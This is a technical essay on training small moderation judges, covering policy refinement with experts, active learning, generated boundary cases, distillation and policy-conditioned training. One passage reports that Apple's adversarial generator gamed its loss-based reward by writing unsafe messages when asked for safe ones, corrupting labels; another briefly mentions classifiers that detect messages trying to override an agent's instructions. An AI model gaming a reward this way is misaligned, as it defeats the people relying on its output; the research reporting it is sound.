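OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) applies the loop to the text of a policy. Experts write the policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts can ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguous definitions and clarify the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and can then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model. OpenAI says the method shortens policy development from months to hours.

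A developer could run this loop on the "dismissive" policy with 50 examples and no training. But the experts may end up with wording that suits one model and confuses people, and agreement on the examples they used to revise the wording is weak evidence of agreement on new ones.

A more recent experiment, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested revised instructions on new cases. Two education experts had written a codebook, the equivalent of a policy, for classifying what mathematics tutors say to students, and had then refined it for six months. The researchers went back to the first version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 tutor remarks. They used the remarks on which the models disagreed to collect feedback from the same two experts in three ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the revisions. The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 other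 remarks that the experts had labelled, choosing from 30 labels.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edited GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions | 52.0% or 53.7%, depending on the version | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions about the disagreements | 60.5% at best | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
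| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | Six months of weekly work |

GPT-5.6 Sol had information about where the models disagreed but not about which side the experts would take, which probably explains why its revisions alone didn't help. The experts could edit its draft quickly, but their edits led to almost no improvement. In the best method, the experts labeled only 120 remarks in total and explained each label.

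He and colleagues conclude that this can shorten months of revision to days. That seems too generous, because the two experts had already spent six months arguing about these categories, and their explanations drew on that work. New experts might give poorer reasons. All three methods also relied on disputed remarks, so the experiment doesn't show that these were more useful than random ones.

Some separate evidence suggests that disagreement among models points to cases that people find ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared a panel of 13 language models with a crowd of people on 280 texts. Two randomly drawn crowd labels for the same text would differ 24% of the time on the texts the models disputed least, and 38% of the time on those they disputed most. But models still agree on many texts that divide people.

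Asking a model directly whether a policy is ambiguous may work less well than applying the policy to real replies. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) constructed 20 policies whose apparent ambiguity didn't match how much raters actually disagreed. Language models' ambiguity ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. These policies were designed to be misleading, so ordinary ones should be easier to rate. Still, applying a draft policy to real replies takes little more effort than asking a model whether the draft is ambiguous.

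### Google's experiment with a few hundred expert labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google's advertising business uses active learning to train models to detect ads that break a policy, with clickbait as the example.

A language model first labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign, using only a prompt and perhaps a few examples. Because fewer than 1% of ads in real traffic are clickbait, most of the labels are "benign", and the model misses many violations. A program then groups similar ads within each label into clusters. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two. Within each overlap, the program finds the most similar pairs of ads with opposite labels. For instance, the model might have labelled "Doctors hate this trick" as clickbait and "The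 trick doctors recommend" as benign.

Experts label both ads in each pair. If there are too many pairs to label, the program selects those that cover more of the range of ads, so that the experts don't spend all their time on similar ones, such as ads that mention tricks or doctors. The labels are then split at random between an evaluation set and a training set, and the model fine-tuned on the training set is used to start the next round.

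Krause and Chang measure progress with Cohen's kappa because they don't assume that an ambiguous ad has a correct label. They compare the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The loop ends when the model's kappa matches the experts' or stops rising.

They tested this with two small models, Gemini Nano-1 and Nano-2, on two tasks. One task was harder than the other, as judged by how well experts agreed. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdworker labels per task.

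| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa between crowdworkers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Rounds before progress stopped | 6 | 5 |
| Expert-labelled ads for training | About 400 | About 250 |
| Expert-labelled ads for evaluation | About 250 | About 150 |
| Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters), crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1, selected ads with expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
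| Nano-2 (3.25 billion parameters), crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-2, selected ads with expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The smaller model hardly changed on either task. It matched the result of 100,000 crowd labels with a few hundred expert ones, which would save money, but a kappa of 0.13 is too low to be much use. The larger model improved by 0.20 and 0.15, and the post's "up to 65%" comes from these gains. No model came close to the experts' agreement with one another. On the harder task, even the best result was below the 0.4 that Krause and Chang describe as generally acceptable.

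The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in production, and the post gives no scores for them. In the published experiments, the training data shrank by a factor of about 250 on the easier task and 400 on the harder one.

### Better cases or better labels?

Google's results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better cases, because the labelers and the share of violations also changed. The comparison models were trained on ordinary ads with crowd labels, about 5% of which were violations. The other models were trained on boundary cases with expert labels, about 40% of which were violations.

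The test may also have favoured the new method. The evaluation ads came from the same selection process as the new training ads, so the models trained on boundary cases were tested on boundary cases too. The models trained on ordinary ads might have compared better on a random sample of traffic.

Krause and Chang report that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, which suggests that clever selection can't make up for careless labelling. Their harder task succeeded at 0.78, so 0.8 can't be a very sharp threshold. Label quality also matters more when hard cases are selected, because people tend to mislabel them more often. Google measured the crowd's kappas of 0.59 and 0.41 on the selected pairs, so the labels on the 100,000 ordinary ads were probably better.

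Two more versions of the experiment would separate the effects, one with experts labeling a few hundred randomly chosen ads and one with crowdworkers labeling the selected pairs. A developer building the dismissive-reply judge could run the first comparison cheaply. The same experts would label 200 selected replies and 200 random ones, and the developer would train a model on each set and test both models on a random sample.

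OpenAI's 2022 experiment is better evidence that selection helps, because it changed only the selection method. But the starting model was trained on public data and still had a lot to learn about real traffic. I expect smaller gains for a judge that already handles the common violations. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer with a rare criterion should pay for both good selection and expert labels, starting with the labels if it can't afford both.

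### Generating boundary cases

Active learning can select only from the conversations a developer already has. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates new cases instead. One model reads a safety policy and proposes a scene that might fall near its boundary, such as puppies for sale in a vending machine. An image generator then produces a picture of the scene. The picture is labeled by the judge being tested, called the target, and by three "raters", which are separate calls to another language model.

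The system keeps an image if it finds either of two signals:

- **Target–rater disagreement:** all three raters agree with one another but not with the target. This suggests that the target has made a mistake, and the image takes the raters' label.
- **Inter-rater disagreement:** the raters split. This suggests that the case or the policy is ambiguous. The raters see one another's arguments and vote again, and if they still disagree, three calls to a stronger model decide by majority.

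Of 392 proposed images, the target and the raters disagreed on 7, and the raters disagreed with each other on 38. The second vote settled 27 of those 38, so only 11 images needed the stronger model.

The researchers put the images in the target model's prompt as examples and did not retrain the model. For each new image, the target received the four most similar examples, taken either from 50 hard images that had caused disagreement or from 350 regular ones. They tested Gemini 3 Flash on 918 images from HoliSafe, a public benchmark, all of which an older model had misclassified when given no policy.

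| What the target received | Unsafe images missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy, no examples | 87.5% | 0.220 |
| Policy only | 41.3% | 0.731 |
| Policy and four regular examples | 29.7% | 0.815 |
| Policy and four hard examples | 24.5% | 0.849 |

Most of the improvement came from the policy. Hard examples then reduced misses by another 17 points, 5 more than regular examples did. They also helped Gemma, a model from a different family, which missed 72.8% of unsafe images with the policy alone, 60.7% with regular examples and 51.5% with hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard examples reduced misses by only 2 points. When older models generated and rated the examples, the gain for Gemini 3 Flash shrank to less than 1 point. On Google's advertising benchmark, where experts had already refined the policy many times, hard examples reduced misses by 2.8 points compared with the policy alone,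 and regular examples increased them slightly.

The HoliSafe results are a weak measure of false alarms, because only 46 of the 918 images were safe. A judge that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 0.97, well above the best result in the table. The target flagged about 20 of the 46 safe images when given hard examples and about 17 when given only the policy, based on the reported precision.

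Liu and colleagues also checked whether disagreement among models identifies images that people find ambiguous. Two experts who knew the policy labelled 100 images selected by model disagreement and 100 from a workflow that ignored it, without knowing which were which. The experts disagreed with each other on 24 images in the first set and 17 in the second. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero. The experts agreed on the other 76 images in the first set, which suggests that models often disagree about cases that people find clear.

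The experiment had no set of 50 regular examples to compare with the 50 hard ones, and the raters' agreement reflects the judgments of a single model. For the dismissive-reply judge, generated conversations seem useful for exploring situations that are rare in the logs, if people label them. But the messages a language model writes for a distressed user may be quite unlike what distressed users actually write.

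### Confident errors and random samples

Models are often confident about cases they get wrong, and uncertainty sampling misses these errors because it selects cases the model is unsure about. For example, an early version of OpenAI's moderation model classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues countered this kind of error with about 69,000 artificial examples, which paired insults with either groups of people or objects such as "black blanket". Sampling from high scores could also turn up a false alarm like this one. A violation with a very low score is harder to find, because neither sampling method selects cases with very low scores.

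Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured what happens to such violations. They trained a small classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of their comments. The first 100 labelled comments included 50 violations, all about Muslims, as might happen if a developer had found them with a keyword search. The classifier then had ten rounds of 100 labels to find hate speech against other religious groups. They ran a similar test on news articles, in which the first examples included world news but no sport.

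| Selection method | Hate speech: omitted groups found | Hate speech: F1 | News: omitted topic found | News: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Uncertainty | 2% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Discriminative | 55% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |

On hate speech, uncertainty sampling did much worse than choosing comments at random. If the only hate speech in a classifier's training data is attacks on Muslims, the classifier gives attacks on Jews or Hindus a low score with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling then never selects those comments for labeling, so the next version of the classifier makes the same mistake.

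Discriminative active learning avoids this by ignoring the classifier's scores. It trains a second model to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones, then selects the items that look least like the labelled ones. Of the 101 violations it found, 94 were about the omitted groups.

Silcock and Löwe found the opposite pattern on news, where uncertainty sampling had the highest F1. Sports articles are easy to recognise once a classifier has seen a few. The hate-speech test was also small, with 63 comments about the omitted groups, and every method had precision below 20%. But "dismissive" is much more like hate speech than sport. If a developer had found the first examples by searching for phrases such as "it's not a big deal", uncertainty sampling might never reach the replies that politely ignore a mention of suicide.

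Uncertainty sampling can also produce a one-sided set of labels. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) simulated it for a tool that sorts job applicants' CVs. Across six labelling budgets of 12 to 120 CVs, it selected only one top-tier CV, and 82% of its selections were irrelevant. The resulting model never dropped a relevant CV, while labelling randomly chosen CVs lost 3% to 4% of the relevant ones. But the model left the hiring committee with more work than if nobody had labelled anything.

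Methods that choose cases by disagreement miss mistakes that all the models share, because the models agree on those cases and nobody reviews them. The comparison of policy wordings by Chakrabarti and colleagues has the same limitation.

Random sampling addresses all of these problems, because every reply has a chance of selection regardless of how the models score it. It is also the simplest way to estimate how often the judge is wrong. However, it takes many expert labels to measure rare failures. If experts read 300 random replies that the judge passed and find no violations, the true rate among passed replies could still be as high as 1%. When only about 1% of all replies are dismissive, the judge could be missing a large share of them. A sensible batch therefore mixes methods, as OpenAI's did in 2022. Perhaps a quarter of the cases could be chosen at random and another quarter because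 they look unlike anything already labelled. After release, user reports can add cases that the judge got wrong with high confidence.

### When to stop

OpenAI's 2023 loop ends when the experts are satisfied with the policy. Google's rule is more exact but has weaknesses. A judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, so a judge that reaches the experts' kappa may still have room to improve. It's also hard to recognise a plateau with so few evaluation cases. For a kappa of 0.38 on 150 ads, the 95% interval is roughly 0.23 to 0.53 if the model flags about as many ads as the experts do, so a real gain of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. If each round adds new evaluation cases from the current boundary, the test may also get harder as the model improves, which would make progress look slower than it is.

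The developer should therefore use the same evaluation set in every round and wait for at least two rounds without improvement.

The next step depends on the last batch of disagreements. If most come from gaps in the policy, more training won't help until someone makes the missing decisions. If most are model errors that survive retraining, the model may be too small. In Google's harder task, Nano-1 stopped improving at 0.13 despite further rounds of labelling, while the larger Nano-2 reached 0.38 with the same method. A plateau is a reason to stop using the same labelling method, but the judge may still be far too inaccurate to release.

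## Training a small model on labelled examples

Once the experts' labels are reasonably settled, the developer can use them to train a small model. The trained model judges each new reply by a single standard, stored in its weights, without using the policy text or further input from the experts. That standard stays the same until someone retrains the model.

### How a label changes the judge

When a judge answers yes or no, its score s depends only on the gap between its raw values for the two answers. The formula for Shieldstral's score can be rearranged to show this:

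s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

Training compares the score with a target y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable reply. The usual measure of the mismatch is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

In the invented labelling round, the first dismissive-reply judge gave a score of 0.06 to the reply that promised the student things would look brighter after a good night's sleep. Both experts had flagged that reply, so the loss is −ln 0.06, or about 2.8. The reply about the eviction notice scored 0.52 and was also a violation, so its loss is 0.65.

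Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Each example pushes the gap between z_yes and z_no in proportion to y − s, which is 0.94 for the first reply and 0.48 for the second. Examples that the judge gets confidently wrong therefore change it most. This helps when the label is right, but a wrong label from a misclick on a clear case has just as large an effect.

### Training on a split vote

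Suppose 7 of 10 annotators flag a reply. The developer can train on the majority label, 1, or on the soft label, 0.7.

| Judge's score | Loss with a target of 1 | Loss with a target of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

If three in ten people found a reply acceptable, training on the majority label still pushes the judge's score toward 1, because the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1. Training on the soft label pushes the score toward 0.7, where the loss is lowest. Both judges would flag the reply at a threshold of 0.5, but only the one trained on the majority label would flag it at 0.8.

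If seven of ten annotators flag a reply, training on their ten votes as separate examples has the same effect as training on a single label of 0.7. A developer can therefore teach a model this uncertainty by collecting one vote on each of many similar replies, provided the model doesn't memorise each one. Majority voting discards how divided the annotators were. If each annotator has a 70% chance of flagging a certain kind of reply, a majority of five will flag 84% of such replies.

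### How much of the model to change

Developers can use labels to revise a judge's instructions or to train some or all of its weights. The amounts of data below are what the systems in this section used, not minimum requirements. Google's advertising models, for example, improved with a few hundred expert labels.

| Method | What the labels change | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | The instructions given to a larger judge | 10 to 100 |
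| Classifier on frozen features | A small network added to the model | About 26,000 in one system, over 500,000 for some risks in another |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | A restricted correction to the model's weights | About 31,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Up to a million or more |

Prompt optimisation requires the least data. MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, a guide to an open-source toolkit for AI developers, describes how experts grade outputs that a judge has already graded. An optimiser then compares the two sets of verdicts and produces a revised judge. The optimiser needs at least 10 examples, but MLflow recommends 50 to 100, with at least 30% positive and 30% negative. A developer whose criterion is rarely violated would therefore have to search for violations first.

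MLflow claims that the revised judges make 30–50% fewer errors than generic prompts, but this is a vendor's figure and the guide includes no test results. The improvement would also be hard to confirm with only 50 test cases. The revised judges are still large models, so they are more useful for labelling data than for checking live messages.

**Frozen features.** Inside a language model, the text becomes long lists of numbers that represent its content. A developer can freeze the model, so that training doesn't change it, and train a small classifier on those numbers. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) does this to detect attacks on AI agents, such as messages that try to override an agent's instructions. Each type of risk has its own classifier:

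h = ReLU(LayerNorm(W₁e + b₁))

z = W₂h + b₂

Here e is the last token's list of numbers, which reflects the whole text. The first layer reduces it to 64 numbers, LayerNorm rescales them, and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero. The second layer produces two values, for "risky" and "not risky", which become a score the same way z_yes and z_no do. If e had 4,096 numbers, the classifier would have about 262,000 weights.

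The classifiers took 45 to 57 milliseconds, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 seconds when the same models wrote out their reasoning. For the 9-billion-parameter model, F1 on user requests was 96.4% with the classifiers and 97.0% with written reasoning. The classifiers did worse at naming the type of risk, with an average F1 of 87.4% against 91.5%.

Ant Group had already fine-tuned the frozen model on about 1.2 million synthetic examples of the same risks, so its features were already adapted to those risks. Adding the classifiers to Llama Guard 3, which had no such training, was a harder test. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that this raised Llama Guard 3's F1 on user requests by 17.6 points, to about 85%. A classifier can only use distinctions that the frozen model already represents, which probably explains the remaining gap. The test labels came from a vote of seven language models,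 so none of these scores measures agreement with people. Two of the seven had also labelled the training data.

**Low-rank fine-tuning** lets the labels change how the model itself processes text, but limits the change. The usual version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original table of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

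In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) compared this method with frozen features while building a moderation model for the Singapore government. The text was often Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They trained both versions on about 31,000 sentences.

| Method | F1 on their own test set | F1 on RabakBench, a Singlish benchmark | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on frozen OpenAI embeddings | 82.9% | 85.8% | 60 seconds on an ordinary processor |
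| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) with LoRA | 82.1% | 89.8% | 16 hours on an A100 graphics processor |

The training data made a much larger difference. With the same classifier design, training only on Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3%, while training only on public English datasets gave 45.3%. The choice of frozen model also mattered, but which model did better depended on the test set. Qwen3 embeddings scored 10 points higher than OpenAI's on the team's own test set but 27 points lower on RabakBench.

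Full fine-tuning gives a model the most freedom to learn new distinctions, but also to memorise mistakes. A larger model won't necessarily perform better. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compares two models fine-tuned on WildGuard's data. A model with 300 million parameters reached an F1 of 0.79, while Mistral-7B, which is more than 20 times as large, reached 0.74. But both models used the same learning rate (the size of each training step), which may have suited the smaller one better.

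A frozen-feature classifier seems the best choice for a first judge of dismissive replies when there are a few thousand expert labels. It trains quickly enough to rebuild after every labelling round. If it keeps missing the same kind of reply after the experts have labelled more examples of it, low-rank fine-tuning is the next thing to try.

### Letting a larger model supply the examples

Few developers can pay people to label hundreds of thousands of replies. Distillation instead uses a large "teacher" model to produce the training data for a small "student" model. The teacher may label existing text, write new examples, or both.

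Fatehkia and colleagues automated nearly everything. People wrote 17 specifications, on subjects such as religious content, diets and financial advice, and language models did the rest:

1. They wrote user messages, some directly about the restricted subject and others that only led towards it.
2. Other models wrote a compliant and a violating reply to each message. Uncensored models wrote the violations, because ordinary ones often refused.
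3. A model wrote a scoring guide for each specification, from 1 for a severe violation to 5 for full compliance.
4. A panel of models scored every reply against every specification, and the average score became the training target.

This produced 27,027 messages and 216,062 replies. The students had 0.4 billion and 2 billion parameters, and their scores differed from the panel's by less than 0.4 points on average. Their AUC, the chance that a compliant reply scores higher than a violating one, was 0.99. Qwen2.5-72B reached only 0.86 with all 17 specifications in its prompt. Prompted models sometimes gave high scores to replies that recommended pork for a lasagne, even though the specification ruled out pork.

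That comparison favours the students, because the panel that scored the test replies had also scored the training data. The AUC also excludes the boundary cases, which are replies with panel scores between 2.5 and 3.5. On four public safety benchmarks, whose labels did not come from the panel, the students had average F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.81, compared with 0.84 for WildGuard. That is a good result for models trained from one-sentence safety specifications. But no public benchmark covered the cultural or dietary specifications, so there is no comparable evidence that people would agree with the students on those.

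Apple's project started from examples written by people, including borderline ones. Language models expanded and paraphrased these and other queries into up to a million synthetic ones, half safe and half unsafe. More synthetic data didn't reliably help. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user messages, the 300-million-parameter model had an F1 of 0.49 without synthetic data, 0.59 with 100,000 synthetic examples and 0.55 with a million. When Ilin and colleagues kept only the synthetic examples that closely resembled real ToxicChat messages, F1 rose to 0.77, though some of that gain may be specific to ToxicChat.

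They also removed training examples whose loss stayed high, assuming the labels were wrong, and this raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.49 to 0.59. For a subjective criterion, though, a high loss may mean that the model has misjudged a correctly labelled example. The reply about a good night's sleep had a correct label and a loss of 2.8, so this kind of cleaning could remove the most useful example for training the judge. An expert should review such cases before anyone deletes them.

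Finally, the Apple team trained a generator to write examples that were difficult for the classifier, with a reward based on the classifier's loss. The generator learned to raise the loss by writing unsafe messages when asked for safe ones, and vice versa, which made the labels wrong. The classifier's F1 on ToxicChat had already fallen from 0.69 to 0.57 after training on examples from a generator without this reward, and it fell to 0.47 after two rounds with the reward. The area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, rose from 0.74 to 0.78 and then fell to 0.69. The initial rise, while F1 fell, suggests that the classifier had become better at ranking messages but that its scores no longer suited the threshold.

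Google's system for detecting offensive ads relies more on people. It was meant to catch ads that are offensive only in combination with a search, such as a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for an eight-year-old's graduation dress (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing User Safety*). Raters labelled pairs of searches and ads, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The team kept labels only from raters who did well on clear test cases, and experts reviewed labels that looked wrong.

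To find more violations, a program linked ads with similar images and landing pages, then spread the "offensive" label from known cases to the ads linked to them. People labelled several thousand of the pairs it found. A Gemini teacher model, trained on these human labels, then labelled billions of pairs, and the student model learned only from the teacher's labels.

On a test set labelled by people, the student's area under the precision–recall curve was more than double that of the previous model, which was trained directly on human labels. The student also had a different architecture, so distillation may not explain the whole gain. In a live experiment, the student cut the number of offensive pairs by more than 80% with no increase in false positives, as judged by another Gemini model. Kumar and colleagues report that when this rater's verdicts on borderline pairs differed from those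 of individual experts, a panel of policy experts agreed with the rater more often, but they give no figures. The teacher and the rater have different architectures, which reduces the risk of shared blind spots, but both are versions of Gemini.

### What people still have to decide

Someone has to write the criterion for each of these systems, but people contribute their judgement at different points after that. At Apple, people wrote seed examples. At Google, they labelled the teacher's training data and continue to update test sets as ideas of what is offensive change. Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six human annotators, then used the three models that matched the annotators best as teachers to label the whole dataset.

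Checking the teacher's labels matters because the student learns from them, including the wrong ones. If the mistakes are random, the student may average them out and become more accurate than the teacher. If they are consistent, the student learns to repeat them, and more labels from the same teacher won't fix that. Suppose a teacher labels every reply containing "your feelings are valid" as caring, and so misses 20 of 200 dismissive replies. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has 100% recall on dismissive replies when measured against the teacher's labels, but 90% against the experts'.

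Google has its teacher rescore samples of live traffic to check that the student hasn't drifted. This can reveal where the student disagrees with the teacher, but not where both are wrong. For the dismissive-reply judge, the experts should therefore label a random sample of the teacher's output before training begins, and the evaluation set should contain only human labels.

### Splitting the criterion into yes/no questions

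All the methods so far train the judge to imitate an overall verdict. A developer can instead ask a model several narrower questions and train a small formula to combine the answers. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) used this approach to compute rewards for training chatbots. It split a policy into "propositions", statements about a reply that are either true or false, and then used rules to rank the replies. In one simplified rule for requests that a chatbot should refuse, a reply earned 7 points if it apologised briefly and said the chatbot couldn't help. It lost 1 point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and a reply with any disallowed content got the lowest score, 1. OpenAI fitted weights to the propositions so that the resulting scores reproduced these rankings.

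For a judge, the developer can fit the weights to people's verdicts with the same logistic regression as in the Annotator Policy Models, using propositions instead of concepts. The formula adds the weights of the true propositions to the baseline and converts the sum into a score. Suppose training on the "dismissive" labels gives a baseline of −3 and weights of 2.5 for playing down a problem, 1.5 for leaving out a problem the user mentioned, 1 for generic advice, and 4 for ignoring a hint of suicide.

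| Reply | True propositions | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five resit tips for the student | Leaves out a problem, generic advice, ignores a hint of suicide | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| "This is usually harmless", with reasons, for the man whose heart skipped a beat | Plays down a problem | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| The resit deadline, for someone who described a terrible month but asked only for the date | Leaves out a problem | −1.5 | 0.18 |

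A rule that counted any "yes" as a violation would flag all three replies. Fitted weights avoid some of the excess harshness that Balagopalan and colleagues found, because people's direct verdicts determine how much each feature counts. The model has only five numbers to learn, so a few hundred labels may be enough, and a reviewer can see why it flagged a reply.

The questions have to suit the criterion. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared ways to split up the task of checking answers against a reference. When the labels measured completeness, splitting the answer into parts was the weakest design on two datasets, and splitting the reference into parts was the strongest on one of them. A likely reason is that checking what an answer contains doesn't reveal what it leaves out. Similarly, a judge for dismissive replies needs questions drawn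 from the user's message, such as whether the reply responds to the news about her parents.

A model can write such questions for each case. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether a reply is complete and on topic, plus three to six that a larger model writes for each request. *Thomson* (2026) describes a judge for legal answers that derives its criteria from an expert answer to each question, and reports that it agreed with experts more closely than a single overall score did. Replies to distressed users, though, usually have no such reference answer to compare against.

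### What the parts may miss

Even a long list of good questions can leave out part of what people respond to. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much, using 42 prediction tasks based on real decisions about texts such as stories, jokes, news articles and research papers. One model for each task combined scores on criteria that programs or language models could apply. Another also learned directly from the full text. They calculated the share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured:

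share = (AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

The criteria's share of the full model's performance is the criteria model's AUC divided by the full model's, after subtracting 0.5 from each to remove the score that guessing would achieve. This share was at least 85% in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. For readers' votes on short stories, the criteria model had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share was 57%.

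On the same story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that adding more would have raised it to 0.668 at most. Better prompts and more flexible ways of combining the criteria didn't bring the criteria model up to the full model's AUC either. Some of the full model's advantage came from shortcuts unrelated to quality, but after correcting for these, its AUC fell towards 0.73, which was still higher than the criteria model's.

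When the two models chose different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model. For story votes, the ratio was 1.5. People who examined texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria model did often mentioned clarity, novelty or a surprising turn. These qualities are hard to define well enough for a model to check.

None of the tasks concerned safety, and replies to distressed users differ from short stories, but tone may work in a similar way. A reply could mention the student's exams, her parents and her hopelessness, suggest a crisis line, and satisfy every proposition about content, yet still read like a form letter. A weighted sum also treats each feature separately, so it can't represent a joke that is kind in one reply and cruel in another unless the developer adds a question about the combination of features.

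A developer can find out whether this matters for "dismissive" by training two judges on the same labels, one using the answers to the questions and the other using the full text. If they do equally well on the evaluation set, the judge that uses the answers is preferable because its verdicts are easier to explain. If the full-text judge does better, experts should read the replies on which the two disagree. Some will point to a missing question, and others will show that the full-text judge has learned a shortcut. If neither explains the difference, the developer can give the judge both the text and the answers.

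## Training a small model to apply a written policy it is given

A judge trained on one set of labels works out its score from the reply alone. A policy-conditioned judge also receives a policy, so it can flag a reply for one service and pass the same reply for another:

fixed standard: score = f(reply)

policy-conditioned: score = f(policy, reply)

Putting a policy in the prompt doesn't ensure that the judge uses it. If a developer places the same "dismissive" policy above every training example, the text can't help the model tell one reply from another, and a model that ignores it can reach the same training loss as one that uses it. A judge that ignores the policy may keep giving the same verdicts after the developer edits it. Adding a few more policies may not be enough. Mistral AI argues that a model trained on a fixed set of policies learns only those policies and can't work out the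 boundary of a new one.

### One reply under two policies

The remedy is to train on cases where policies disagree. In an invented example, the student who can't see the point of anything receives this reply: "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting. You can call this crisis line at any time." Two services have different policies:

> **Counselling service:** A reply is dismissive if it mocks the user, or if it answers a hint of suicide with only sympathy and a referral.

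> For a timetable assistant, a reply is dismissive if it mocks the user or answers a hint of suicide without giving a crisis line. Sympathy and a referral are enough.

| Reply to the student | Counselling service | Timetable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and a crisis line | Violation | Acceptable |
| Sympathy and a question about whether she is thinking of suicide | Acceptable | Violation |
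| "Maybe try studying next time!" | Violation | Violation |

A judge that ignores the policy has to give the reply with the crisis line the same score, s, in both training examples. Its average loss on the two is

L = −½ [ln s + ln(1 − s)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when s is 0.5. At that score, one label pushes the score up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, so the model can reduce the loss further only by scoring the reply differently under the two policies. A judge that reads the policy can score the reply 0.95 for the counselling service and 0.05 for the timetable assistant, which reduces the loss to 0.05.

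The mocking reply doesn't push the model to use the policy, since both policies forbid it. If two policies disagreed on only 5% of the training replies, ignoring the policy would add about 0.03 to the average loss, and training might never eliminate that. The developer therefore needs many replies on which the policies disagree. Each policy should also forbid some replies that the other allows, as is the case here. Otherwise the model could learn that one policy is strict and the other lenient, without learning what either one forbids.

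### How CoPE learned from contradictory policies

Chakrabarti and colleagues call this method Contradictory Example Training. Each training example for their model, CoPE, consists of a policy, a piece of content and the label that the content should get under that policy. They built the examples in four steps:

1. They wrote a moderately strict "seed" policy for each of seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which they defined as rudeness towards other people in the conversation.
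2. For each seed they made four more versions, ranging from very permissive to extremely strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. They also reworded each version.
3. For some subjects, they then made three to five small edits to each of the five versions, such as taking one group off a list of protected groups. They left the rest of the wording alone. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject.
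4. They labelled the same content under every version, merged the results and used low-rank fine-tuning to train Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

The reworded versions should stop the model from relying on particular phrases. The small edits should teach it to notice when a single missing phrase changes the answer.

The policies don't have to be sensible. A rule that bans threats against three groups and allows them against everyone else is useful for training, as long as it settles each case. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model trained on policies at both extremes can apply any policy in between.

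This method needs a separate set of labels for every policy, which would be expensive to produce by hand. The team therefore gets the labels from Binocular Labeling, its procedure for finding ambiguous wording. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewords the policy, and SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the content under both wordings. If the two labels match, the team keeps the label without review, and if they differ, a person chooses the one that better fits the original policy.

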